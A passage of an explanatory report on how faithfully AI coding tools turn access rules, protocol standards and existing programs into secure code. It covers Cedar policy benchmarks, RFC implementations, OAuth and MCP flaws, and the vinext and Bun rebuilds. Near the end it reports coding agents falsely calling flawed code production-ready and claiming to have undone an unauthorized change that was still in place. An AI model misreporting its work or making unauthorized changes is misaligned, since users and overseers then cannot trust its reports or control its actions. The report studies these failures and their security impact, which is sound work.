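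In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested two stronger models on 375 invented scenarios, many of which combine restrictions with exceptions. Each model had one attempt per scenario. The solver then ran checks, some setting an upper limit on access and others requiring certain requests to succeed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Cedar | 97.9% | 100% |
| Passed every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
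| Upper-limit checks failed | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Required-access checks failed | 20.3% | 12.4% |

Both models gave too much access more often than too little. In one scenario, only finance managers may issue payments, and only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but this requirement doesn't apply to requests from the company network. Zhou and colleagues show a policy for this scenario that looks natural but is wrong. In plain words, it contains two permissions:

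```
permit a finance manager to issue a payment
    if it is business hours and the invoice is approved

permit a finance manager to issue a payment
    if the request comes from the company network
```

The exception was supposed to lift only the approval requirement, but as a separate permission it also lifts the business-hours requirement. One fix is a rule that forbids all payments outside business hours, because in Cedar a matching prohibition overrides any permission.

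A pass rate of one third may understate what the models can do, because a policy fails if it misses a single check. Scenarios in the full dataset average between seven and eight checks. GPT-6 Astra passed 69% of the individual checks and Claude Opus 5 passed 73%.

The checks may also contain mistakes. AutoCedar generated them with GPT-5.5, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample for agreement with the text. If the checks were wrong about as often as AutoCedar's targets in the 200-case experiment, roughly one time in ten, these mistakes would account for only a small part of the failures. Unclear wording could also have caused some failures. The researchers made the permitted and forbidden cases in the payment scenario more explicit for publication, so the models may have worked from a vaguer version.

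Training on similar examples helped. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote correct policies for 46.9% of the scenarios after training on about 5,400 verified examples. In a separate experiment where every scenario concerned one fictional organisation with a fixed schema, training on 1,024 cases raised the model's score on new combinations of rules from 7.8% to 94.9%. This suggests that much of the difficulty is learning how one organisation's wording maps onto its schema. However, the same process produced the training and test cases, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that process.

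Results for cloud permissions also vary widely between models. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models explained real cloud policies and then tried to rebuild them from the explanations. The explanations were fluent, but the rebuilt policies often differed from the originals. Vatsa and colleagues cite equivalence rates of 45.8% for models without extended reasoning and 93.7% for models with it.

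### Losing a condition after translation

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports the lowest rate of dropped conditions. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, filled in a fixed template for each of 714 sentences from public requirements documents, including sentences from ACRE. Ordinary code then turned each template into a policy in a format from NIST, the US standards institute. The output was faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of cases, against 89.5% when the same model wrote the rules directly. Four of the 31 errors were dropped conditions. The most common error, with 18 cases, was recording a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another.

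These figures are not directly comparable with the Cedar results. Only 98 of the 715 resulting permissions had a condition, so most of the sentences had none for the model to lose. The definition of faithful is also more lenient, because it allows minor problems such as a missing small detail or a resource name that is too general, and a name that is too general can widen access. With no problems allowed, the template method scored 77.0% and direct writing 69.6%.

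Even correctly translated rules were not always enforced correctly. NIST's engine cannot evaluate conditions, so the first version of the exported policies granted all 98 conditional permissions whether or not their conditions were met. For example, a student allowed to register only before a deadline could have registered after it. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out and lists them for the application to check. Someone then has to write that check in the application's code, where the condition can get lost again.

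To catch errors of meaning, the system turns each rule back into an English sentence and asks a model whether it means the same as the source. Together with a few fixed checks, this flagged 26 of the 31 faulty translations. The five it missed included three of the four that had dropped a condition.

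## How faithfully do AI tools implement a published protocol standard?

A protocol standard can be as long as a book, while an access rule takes a sentence or two. The current standard for TCP, the protocol that delivers much of the internet's data reliably and in order, has nearly 270,000 characters. Programs that follow the same standard have to exchange messages, so developers soon notice a message in the wrong format, but they have far less reason to notice when a program accepts a message it should have refused.

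In experiments, AI tools made almost no mistakes with message formats but made more with states and conditions. When given a prepared list of security rules, several current models implemented nearly all of them. In real software, however, important checks have been missing even when the people in charge knew the standard well.

### From the text of a standard to a program

Long, Su and Han (2026), in *LLMs Unleashed*, built a system that turns an RFC into C or C++ code in three stages:

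1. A model reads the RFC and writes an implementation guide, which lists the protocol's components, what each one does and where the RFC describes it.
2. A model writes the code from this guide. A simple protocol needs only one request. For TCP, the model writes a central module that keeps track of the connection, then further modules that build on it.
3. The system checks whether the code compiles, whether its messages have the right format and whether it behaves as the RFC requires.

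Long and colleagues tested four protocols. Three are simple: ICMP (which the ping command uses to check whether a machine responds), IGMP (which lets machines join a group that receives the same data) and NTP (which sets clocks). They treat these three as stateless, meaning that a program can handle each message without remembering earlier ones. The fourth, TCP, is stateful, so the right response to a message depends on whether the connection is opening, open or closing.

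On the simple protocols, two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba scored 96% to 100% for message format. They scored 100% for behaviour on ICMP and IGMP, and NTP had no behaviour score. TCP was harder:

| Model | Message format | State management | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 100% | 60–82% | 61–86% |
| Qwen-coder | 100% | 61–71% | 56–95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 67–75% | 66–71% |

The state management score is the share of TCP's state transitions that the code covers. The behaviour score covers things like the order of the messages that open a connection. The ranges come from giving the model the guide alone, with excerpts from the RFC, or with a summary. A summary raised Qwen2.5-Plus's behaviour score from 61% to 86%, while raw excerpts lowered Qwen-coder's from 95% to 56%.

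Splitting the document made the first stage worse. Long and colleagues scored the lists of components from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and superfluous entries. Qwen2.5-Plus scored 0.84 when given the whole TCP standard at once, while splitting it into fixed-length pieces gave scores of around 0.6. Processing it chapter by chapter also worked poorly, because the model lost track of earlier chapters and filled the list with redundant detail. The score covers large components, such as the one that handles timeouts, so it doesn't measure how many individual requirements were kept.

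Some requirements are clear only when two parts of a standard are read together. For example, the TCP standard's text on closing a connection mentions one signal, but its diagram shows that signal combined with another. Models that relied on the text usually sent the first signal alone, and the other machine did not respond. Adding the diagram's sequence to the prompt improved the scores for these signals by 3 to 20 percentage points.

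The TCP code also needed human help. Long and colleagues wrote the checksum functions by hand and patched the numbering of the data. After that, nine of ten programs could open a connection to a Linux machine, exchange data and close the connection.

These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. The samples are also small, at ten programs per condition, and Long and colleagues advise against interpreting the compilation and behaviour figures statistically. The choice of tests is a larger limit for security. The programs exchanged messages with ordinary systems that follow the standard, so a program could still do well even if it accepted messages it should refuse.

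### Extracting the conditions

*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested how well models understand protocol standards, without asking them to write code. It asked eight models questions about 16 protocols. The newest models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the current state and an event, the models named the next state correctly 80% of the time, but given two states, they correctly named the condition that leads from one to the other only 36% of the time.

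Both averages include runs in which the models saw no text from the standard. Most models got about 90% of the conditions right when they were given a table of all the states and conditions. When they were given relevant passages that an expert had picked out of the RFC, they got between 19% and 29% right. The models struggled to extract conditions from prose but could use them once someone had extracted them.

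One common error was to return only half of a condition, such as A where the standard requires both A and B. Access policies lose qualifiers in the same way. In a protocol, the missing half may be a security check. For example, a program should accept a reply only if the reply answers an open request *and* comes from the address the request was sent to.

Strict marking probably explains part of the low score. One researcher prepared the reference answers, and one of the two automatic judges often rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Standards can also be unclear to any reader. Chen and colleagues cite an instruction in the standard for SCTP, another transport protocol, for a program to reply with "the same parameters" as before. The phrase has two plausible readings, and a program that follows the wrong one lets an attacker take over the connection.

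### Current models with a list of security rules

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacked the programs that AI tools wrote. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-3, but none from OpenAI or Google. Every model ran as a coding agent in Claude Code and wrote four Python programs:

- a DNS resolver, which looks up the network address behind a name such as example.com and has to reject forged answers
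- a gateway that reassembles data after the network has split it into fragments
- a forwarder that passes web requests to another server
- a firewall that decides which traffic to let through.

In the most complete setting, the agents received a functional specification, a security specification and a few functional tests, and they had up to three rounds to repair failures. No setting included the full RFCs. The researchers then ran 26 attacks, each aimed at one rule. To make sure each attack could succeed only if its rule was missing, they wrote secure versions of the four programs. Each attack had to fail against the secure version and succeed once they switched off the check for that rule.

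| Program | Successful attacks, median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 15% | 11–23% |
| Fragment reassembly | 0% | 0–19% |
| Web request forwarder | 0% | 0–25% |
| Firewall | 0% | 0% |

The DNS result looks worse than the others mainly because Li and colleagues deliberately left one rule out of the security specification. Under that rule, a resolver varies the capital letters in the name it asks about and rejects any reply that doesn't repeat them exactly, which makes a reply harder to forge. One model never produced a resolver, and the 42 resolvers written by the other 14 all lacked this check. Yet when the researchers asked those 14 models which security checks a resolver needs, 13 mentioned it.

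That is a specification failure in Farinha's terms. Li and colleagues then added a paragraph requiring the check and had the models write new resolvers. The attack succeeded in 13 of 38 runs (34%), down from 100%. Those 13 were capability failures, because the resolvers implemented a written rule incorrectly.

According to the published rates, attacks on rules stated in the original DNS specification succeeded about 4% of the time across all 14 models. For six of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, three of 27 DNS attacks (11%) succeeded. All three targeted the check that the specification left out, so these models' resolvers withstood every attack on a stated rule.

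Most of those failures concerned one rule in the specification, which limits how long resolvers keep an answer. Seven models each wrote at least one resolver that kept an answer for the full time stated in it, however long. The functional tests checked that a resolver deletes an answer when its time runs out, but not that it enforces an upper limit.

When Kimi-2.6 wrote the reassembly program without the security specification, its instructions still included a note on how to handle overlapping fragments. None of the three programs it wrote followed the note, but all three passed every functional test. Attacks succeeded in 22 of the 25 runs with a clear outcome. When Kimi-2.6 also received the full security specification, attacks succeeded in 2 of 27.

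Other changes to the specification had smaller effects. Another DNS rule says that a server may only provide information about names it is responsible for. Adding a worked example of this rule made no difference to four Claude models, which failed the relevant attack in 2 of 12 runs both with and without it. Deleting a single rule from the reassembly specification seemed to weaken other checks. The overall attack rate rose from 2% to 5% or 6%, depending on which rule was deleted, but Li and colleagues do not regard this effect as confirmed.

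Working from a prepared list of rules is easier than finding the rules in a long standard. Long and colleagues used real standards with old models and no attacks, while Li and colleagues used attacks and recent models but no full standards. Neither experiment shows how many of a standard's security requirements a current model would find and implement by itself.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account at another service without learning the password. A typical login has four steps:

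1. The application sends the user's browser to the service, along with the application's identifier and a redirect address to which the browser should return.
2. The user logs in and approves the request.
3. The service sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which it then uses to reach the account.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the code, so the service must check that the address in each request is one the application has registered. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) adds a second protection. The application generates a secret and sends a value derived from it in step 1, then reveals the secret in step 4. Someone who steals the code can't use it without the secret.

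In March 2025, Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites and applications, had a new library in beta that handles the service's side of OAuth 2.1. According to the project's README, as gregorywegory quoted it on the forum Hacker News, the library was "largely written with the help of Claude", with no percentage given, and Cloudflare engineers thoroughly reviewed the output for security and compliance with the standards. The project's history includes the prompts, and duncan.dev's *Cloudflare’s OAuth provider written by Claude* notes that almost every feature took several rounds of refinement.

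In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Kenton Varda, the engineer behind the library, estimated that the work took days instead of weeks or months. He called it a "pretty ideal use case" because both the standard and the platform were well known.

Cloudflare disclosed two flaws on 1 May 2025. One of them, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), was that the library checked the redirect address when an application exchanged its code (step 4) but not when the login began (step 1). The advisory describes the missing check as much more important than the one the library performed. The flaw could let an attacker impersonate a user, but only if the service automatically approved applications that the user had approved before.

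The advisory calls the omission a "well-known, basic mistake". It adds that the library's author knew the rule and thought about it a lot during the design, but "somehow, forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code".

The other flaw, described in Cloudflare's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), let an attacker make the library skip its PKCE check. PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0 but is mandatory in the draft of OAuth 2.1, which the library implements. Cloudflare rated the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed it as 9.8. The two used different versions of the scoring system, but they also differed on the damage. Cloudflare treats PKCE as an additional layer of defence and rated the effect as limited, whereas the national database listed it as severe. Version 0.0.5 of the library fixed both flaws.

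The advisories don't show whether Claude made these mistakes, because neither mentions Claude or identifies who wrote the faulty lines. They also don't show whether the author's prompts included the redirect rule, so the omission could be either a capability failure or a specification failure. In either case, an expert who knew the rule reviewed the code and did not notice that it was missing.

### Cloudflare's Matrix server

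Matrix is an open messaging standard that lets people on independently run servers share a chat room. Each server has to decide for itself whether an incoming event is allowed, based partly on power levels, which determine who may do what in a room.

In January 2026, Kuntz announced on Cloudflare's blog, in *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, that a Matrix server now ran on the company's platform. The project's page originally described the software as "production-grade" and had a button for installing it, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims*.

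Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, replied on the Matrix Foundation's site that the code was not yet a functional server. It did not check permissions or enforce power levels, and it lacked the shared record of events that lets servers agree on the state of a room. InfoQ also reports that the code still contained a reminder to add an authorization check.

About six hours after publication, Cloudflare added a note that the server was a proof of concept and a personal project, but it left the main technical claims in place. The revised post still says the project ported Matrix's "event authorization, room state resolution, cryptographic verification". Hodgson and InfoQ found the first two missing. The post is also unreliable in smaller ways, such as illustrating a TypeScript program with Rust code.

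The evidence that an AI tool wrote this server is weaker than it is for the OAuth library. Kuntz's post doesn't mention using an AI tool. Commenters inferred that Kuntz had used one from signs such as a misaligned diagram and scattered reminders. Hodgson discussed the risks of prototyping with a language model but did not establish that Kuntz had done so.

Unlike the OAuth library, which lacked one check at one step, the Matrix server lacked most of its authorization rules. Matrix experts recognised the problem within hours.

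### What two cases can show about frequency

The two cases show that such gaps occur, and the OAuth library shows that they can occur even when the standard is well known and experts review the code. The cases can't show how often gaps occur, because nobody knows how many protocol implementations AI tools have written.

The cases are not a random sample either. People wrote about them because something had gone wrong, and they rarely write about faithful implementations. Both cases come from Cloudflare, as does vinext, an AI-written rebuild of a web framework. Cloudflare publishes its code and, for the OAuth library, its prompts, so outsiders can find its mistakes more easily than those of companies that publish neither.

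### How MCP servers follow their authorization standard

To estimate how often implementations follow a standard, researchers need to test many of them. They have begun doing this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server might let an AI assistant read a company's customer records. The first version of the standard did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. A March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 the required framework for authorization over the web and required client applications to use PKCE.

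Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.6% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Some servers have nothing to protect, and most of those the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. But one gave open access to more than 5,000 customer records.

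Another 2,428 servers used OAuth. The researchers could test only 119 of them from start to finish, because many of the others were duplicates, didn't work or were open only to a company's own staff. All 119 had at least one flaw. The results for the protections that failed in Cloudflare's library were:

| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
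| Doesn't check the redirect address strictly | 28 | 23.5% |
| Lets anyone register an application with any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |

The last flaw undermines the redirect check, because comparing an address with the registered ones gives little protection if anyone can register any address. MCP servers tend to allow this because many different applications need to connect to them, and approving each by hand would be slow.

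These rates don't measure broken MUST requirements, because the MCP standard lists both PKCE enforcement and limits on registered addresses as SHOULD. Zhou and colleagues recommend raising both to MUST. The 119 servers were also probably not all written independently. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers used ready-made OAuth software, in which case one omission in that software could appear in the results many times.

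Shared software can also improve security. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers from two public directories. Of the 56 on the hosting platform Smithery, 53 (94.6%) required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its login system in front of every server, so individual developers don't have to build one. The group hosted elsewhere is small, and Sohail recorded only whether a server rejected unauthenticated requests, not whether it enforced PKCE.

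Neither study recorded who or what wrote the servers. AI tools probably wrote some of them, since many developers now use these tools, but the results can't be split by author and so aren't direct evidence about AI-written code. Zhou and colleagues blame a fast-changing standard and developers who built only what they needed to make the connection work.

### OAuth in code written by people

People also left these protections out before AI tools could write whole servers. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 OAuth providers in 2022. Zhou and colleagues report that 97 of the providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and that 43% of the providers that supported PKCE could be made to drop it.

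That 43% is not directly comparable with the 68.1% for MCP servers, because it leaves out providers without PKCE, while the MCP figure covers every server tested. PKCE was also still optional under OAuth 2.0. The 2022 study does show that a high rate of missing OAuth checks is not a sign of AI authorship.

Two studies from 2026 compare people and AI tools more directly, and they disagree. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) examined programs that people wrote, with or without an AI assistant, to let users log in through Google. No program in either group used PKCE or validated the "state" value, a random value that lets an application confirm that a reply belongs to a login it started.

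In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), by contrast, models reliably added PKCE to their OAuth code, while human answers posted on the programming site Stack Overflow left it out. The models lost points for writing a placeholder for the application's password directly into the code, where a developer might later put the real one. The shorter human answers left that part to the reader. Age may explain some of the difference in PKCE use. The human answer printed in the paper relies on a module that exists only in Python 2, so it may date from when few developers used PKCE.

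## What is lost when software is rebuilt from its tests?

Most software has no published standard, so the best record of what a program should do is often the program itself and its test suite, the automatic tests that its developers run after every change. A coding agent rebuilding a program can use the suite as a specification by running the tests, reading the failures and changing its code until every test passes. But if a security rule has no test, the agent has to learn of it some other way, and some rules exist only in the original program's behaviour.

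In the most detailed public case, a rebuild of the web framework Next.js lost several access rules that the original enforced. A port of Bun, a larger program, seems to have stayed closer to its original, but the agents that wrote it worked from the original code as well as the tests.

### Next.js in a week

Next.js is a web framework, which is ready-made code on which developers build web applications. Its maker, Vercel, also hosts applications and designed the framework's output for its own platform. Cloudflare, a direct competitor, wanted to host Next.js applications too, so in February 2026 it released vinext, which offers developers the same functions as Next.js but produces output that runs on other platforms.

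Faulkner, an engineering manager, describes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* directing Claude through more than 800 sessions in under a week, at a cost of about $1,100. Gergely, in the software industry newsletter *The Pulse*, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and puts the new code at about 67,000 lines, compared with 194,000 for the core of Next.js.

The work followed a loop:

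1. Faulkner defined a task, such as reproducing one module of Next.js.
2. Claude wrote the code and tests for it.
3. The test suite ran.
4. If the tests passed, the code went into the project. If not, Claude received the error messages and tried again.

AI agents also reviewed proposed changes, and other agents acted on their comments. Faulkner attributes much of the speed to the existing Next.js tests, which provided "a specification we could verify against mechanically".

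The finished suite had more than 1,700 tests, plus 380 that ran in a browser. Some came directly from Next.js, but Faulkner does not say how many. Claude wrote others together with the code they check, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

Faulkner reported that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface. A critic posting as @feedthejim objected that this figure includes partial support and comes from a 52-item checklist, whereas Next.js has 13,708 test cases. If the two projects count tests the same way, vinext's whole suite was less than a sixth the size of Next.js's.

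The announcement called vinext experimental and advised caution, but also mentioned customers already running it in production. Gergely points out that "in production" here meant a beta site.

### What the auditors found

Within days, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch (@rauchg), posted that the company had found seven vulnerabilities in vinext and reported them to Cloudflare. Two were critical, two high, two medium and one low in severity.

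Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes a wider search, in which the security firm ran its AI scanner on the code overnight and got 45 findings. One of its researchers then removed false positives and minor issues and validated 24 findings by hand. Hacktron labeled four of these critical, seven high, eight medium and five low or informational. The firm warns that its model's severity ratings are often wrong and that many of the findings share a cause, so they do not represent 24 separate missing rules.

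Everyone involved had something to gain. Vercel was defending its product against a rival, Hacktron sells the scanner, and Cloudflare wanted developers to move to its platform. The evidence that the flaws exist is stronger than the evidence for their number or severity. By Hacktron's account, Cloudflare fixed the flaws Hacktron had reported, and Vercel independently found a few of the same ones. Because of that overlap, Hacktron's and Vercel's totals can't be added together.

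All four critical findings broke the same rule, that data from one user's request must never reach another's. vinext stored some details of the current request where other requests could overwrite them, so one user could receive another's session. The fault appears only when two users send requests at the same time, and Hacktron explains that the tests sent only one request at a time.

### Three missing rules

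Next.js lets developers write middleware, code that runs before a request reaches its page. Many applications put their login check there, so a request that bypasses the middleware also bypasses the check. Two of the three findings below concern middleware, and the other concerns a cache, which stores answers so the application doesn't have to fetch them again.

Suppose an application fetches each user's profile from an internal service and caches the response for a minute. vinext identified cached responses by the address and content of the request, but not its credentials. One user's profile could therefore be sent to another user, or to a visitor who had not logged in. The missing rule is that users with different credentials must not share a cached response.

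According to Hacktron, Next.js enforces this rule, but neither its interface documentation nor its tests contain it. The firm believes the rule grew out of incidents in live systems. If so, an agent could have found it only by studying the original code or its history. Hacktron is the only source for the claim and does not describe how it searched the documentation and tests. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, repeats the claim but took it from Hacktron.

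The second finding concerns API routes, which return data to programs instead of pages to people. Next.js runs middleware on these routes unless the developer limits it, but vinext lost that rule and skipped them by default. If an application that checks logins in middleware moved from Next.js to vinext, the developer would still see the login page in front of protected pages, but the routes supplying the data would return it to anyone.

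The documentation apparently included this rule, since Hacktron warns that the change will cause problems for developers who follow it. Hacktron doesn't mention whether Next.js has a test for the rule. If Next.js does have one, vinext's suite can't have included a working copy, because vinext's code would have failed it.

In the third finding, the middleware and the router, which selects the page, interpreted the same address differently. A character in a web address can be written in several ways, so a server has to convert the address to a standard form before comparing it with anything. vinext did part of this conversion before the middleware ran and the rest afterwards, so the middleware could fail to recognise a protected address that the router then recognised and served. The missing rule is that every layer must interpret the address in the same way.

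Next.js converts the address once and passes the result through every stage, whereas vinext had five separate entry points. Hacktron judged the code in each layer correct on its own. The firm cites no documentation or test for the rule that every stage must use the same converted address, and it remarks that nobody writes tests for a mismatch between layers. The rule was probably in neither the documentation nor the tests, because the structure of Next.js made it unnecessary to write down.

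### A test that nobody copied

A fourth rule was in the Next.js tests. Next.js raises an error if a middleware file lacks its required function, but vinext silently let every request through. In *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, @southpolesteve traced the omission to how the project chose its tests. The developers listed the features that vinext implemented and then looked for matching Next.js tests. They already had some tests for middleware, so they counted it as covered and never opened the directory containing the test for this rule.

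| Rule | In the documentation? | In the Next.js tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Users with different credentials must not share a stored answer | No, according to Hacktron | No, according to Hacktron |
| The login check covers interface routes by default | Apparently | Unknown |
| Every layer acts on the same reading of an address | Probably not | Probably not |
| A middleware file without the expected function causes an error | Unknown | Yes, but nobody copied the test |

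Copying the whole test suite would have caught the last omission but, if Hacktron is right, not the first.

Passing tests during development also did not guarantee that the finished product would work. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a flaw that the code review company cubic found in vinext. Next.js 16 allows a new name for the middleware function. vinext recognised this name in development but ignored it in production, so a login check could work on the developer's machine but not run once the application went live.

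Sanglé-Ferrière argues that the model could not have known about the new name because Next.js 16 came out after its training. That can't be the whole explanation, since vinext handled the name correctly during development. Faulkner also saw Claude read Next.js's internal code to trace a bug, so the model had access to newer information. cubic claims to have found hundreds of other bugs and security issues, but the article doesn't list them, and it promotes the company's scanner.

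vinext's *Agent Guidelines* now require coding agents to search the Next.js tests before starting any new feature or fix. According to the guidelines, the project had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js". They also list four places that handle requests and must stay consistent with one another.

### Tests that demand the wrong thing

A test can also contain a requirement that the original program never had. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that examines an existing web application, records its inputs and outputs, and generates tests from its behaviour. A separate coding agent then rebuilds the application from this material.

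In two cases, a generated test captured an error in the tool's measurement instead of what the application should do, and the agent built that error into the new program as if it were a requirement. This could affect security. For example, if a tool is logged in as an administrator when it records a page, and the resulting test requires the page to appear but leaves out the login, an agent could pass the test by showing the page to everyone.

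Two cases, in two applications and with models of different strength, show that this can happen but not how often. Both applications were Fawcett's own, and Fawcett ran the trials. In October 2026, Fawcett froze the report and corrected or withdrew several of its claims, including the claim that automatic checks had reliably enforced the tool's building rules. Fawcett did not mention these two cases in the corrections.

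The same report includes an extreme example of how little the visible tests can show. An agent rebuilding an online shop with 83 routes passed all 20 tests it had received and none of the 12 that Fawcett had withheld. All 12 failed because the agent had not built the parts they tested. It had been told to build only what a failing test required.

### Porting Bun from its source code

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

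| | vinext | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Main reference | Next.js documentation and tests | the original source code |
| Size of the new code | about 67,000 lines | about 780,000 lines |
| Time | under a week | 11 days |
| Cost of the model | about $1,100 | about $165,000 |
| Tests | over 1,700, plus 380 in a browser | about 60,000 on Linux |

Claude translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file, with about 64 instances working in parallel, and changed the program's behaviour as little as possible. For each file, two more instances looked for mistakes. Unwritten rules are more likely to be kept this way, because even a check that nobody had documented or tested was in the Zig code, and omitting it would have left a visible difference between the two files.

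The test suite was useful because it was written in TypeScript and so didn't depend on the language of the program it tested. Willison (2026) notes that it could therefore serve as a conformance suite. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the entire suite had passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

This was strong evidence that the port behaved like the original wherever there was a test, but not that it was secure. After merging the code, Sumner held back the release while the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes. The team also fixed what the security reviews found, but Sumner doesn't say how many problems there were or how severe they were, so we can't tell how many vulnerabilities had passed the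 tests.

The port also introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code performed an action inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption. Rust release builds leave out the corresponding assertion, so the action was lost too. This affected only a feature for reloading pages during development. A security check written the same way would have worked in the developers' builds but been missing from the released program, much like the login check that cubic examined.

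A faithful port copies the original's mistakes as well as its rules. One regression exposed an error in the original that could make the program write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program instead of allowing the write. That protection came from the language, not the tests, and it is limited because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler guarantees less.

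The method may not be the only reason that Bun fared better than vinext. Sumner used a newer model and spent about 13 times as much on it per line. Bun also leaves most access decisions to the applications that run on it, so it had fewer access rules to lose. And an outside audit like Hacktron's might have found more problems in Bun, but Sumner's account doesn't include one.

Other rebuilds show that an agent can lose a program's rules even when it has the original program. The message board that Xint scanned was a rewrite of an existing one, yet it failed to enforce finer access rules. Fawcett also summarises *AgentModernize*, an experiment with old telecom and banking programs. Its system extracted more than 90% of the rules in a reference list, but the rebuilt programs matched the required behaviour only 23% of the time on average when it used GPT-4o-mini, a now very old model. *AgentModernize*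 attributes most of the loss to writing the code rather than finding the rules.

### Are first versions by people just as fragile?

Hacktron does not blame AI alone for vinext's flaws. It argues that first versions written by people are "just as fragile" and are almost always easy targets in its own audits, though it gives no figures.

PentesterLab gives an example that supports part of this argument. The module url-parse, a lightweight alternative to established programs for reading web addresses, had millions of downloads a week. In under two years, researchers reported six vulnerabilities in it, each involving an edge case that the older programs already handled. People can evidently lose unwritten rules in a rewrite too, but one example chosen to make that point can't show that they lose as many.

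Mature software breaks the same rules. In May 2026, Vercel released fixes for 13 flaws in Next.js. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three of them as high-severity middleware bypasses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44575* (2026) describes one of the three, which let requests using some forms of a page's address reach the page without matching the rule meant to protect it. This flaw is very similar to vinext's address fault. GitLab's *CVE-2026-64642* (2026) records another bypass in July.

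The 13 recent flaws in Next.js weaken the idea that only an AI tool would make such a mistake, although they are not evidence about first versions, because Next.js is about ten years old. They also show a benefit of building separately, since a perfect copy of Next.js would have contained all of them. Cloudflare says the latest version of vinext had none of them, partly because it lacked some of the affected functions. Cloudflare was assessing its own product, and its statement covers only those flaws.

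Hacktron's 24 findings and Vercel's 13 don't show that vinext was about twice as insecure, because Hacktron's came from an overnight scan of new code and Vercel's from a single release of a framework that researchers have examined for years. A fair comparison would need a human-written version of the Next.js interface, audited in the same way. Faulkner reports that several companies, including Cloudflare, had tried to build one before and that none had succeeded.

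The claim that people's first versions are *equally* fragile is therefore untested. AI has more clearly shortened the time to a first version. vinext took a week to build, and in the first weeks after its announcement, developers could install a framework that appeared nearly complete while auditors were still finding access rules it lacked. Its first beta came some 20 weeks after the announcement (*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*), and Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js applications on its platform.

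## Why do AI tools drop rules without saying so?

A coding agent can leave out a written rule and still report that the work is finished. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding agents, describes one that presented code with 16 serious SQL injection flaws as ready for production. Another agent repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorized change that was still in place.

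Researchers have proposed several reasons why AI tools drop rules they were given, which is a separate problem from rules that nobody stated. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments on essays and formatting, not on programs.

| Proposed cause | What the main experiments tested | Code? | Security? | Evidence that it makes tools drop security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many rules at once | short texts | no | no | weak |
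| Long sessions | answer formats, code comments | partly | no | weak |
| A demanding main task | answer formats | no | no | weak |
| Settling for a weaker rule | changes to real projects | yes | no | moderate |
| Repeated repair | cloud configurations, small programs | yes | yes | strongest, but from older models |
| Building on earlier mistakes | changes to real projects | yes | no | strong for code in general, indirect for security |

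None of these experiments tracked a current model as it dropped a security rule from a long specification, so the causes are still partly inferred.

### Why a missing check produces no error

A computer reports an error when it reaches an instruction it cannot carry out. When a permission check is missing, the remaining instructions are all still valid, so the computer reports no error. The booking program that checks only login therefore runs normally.

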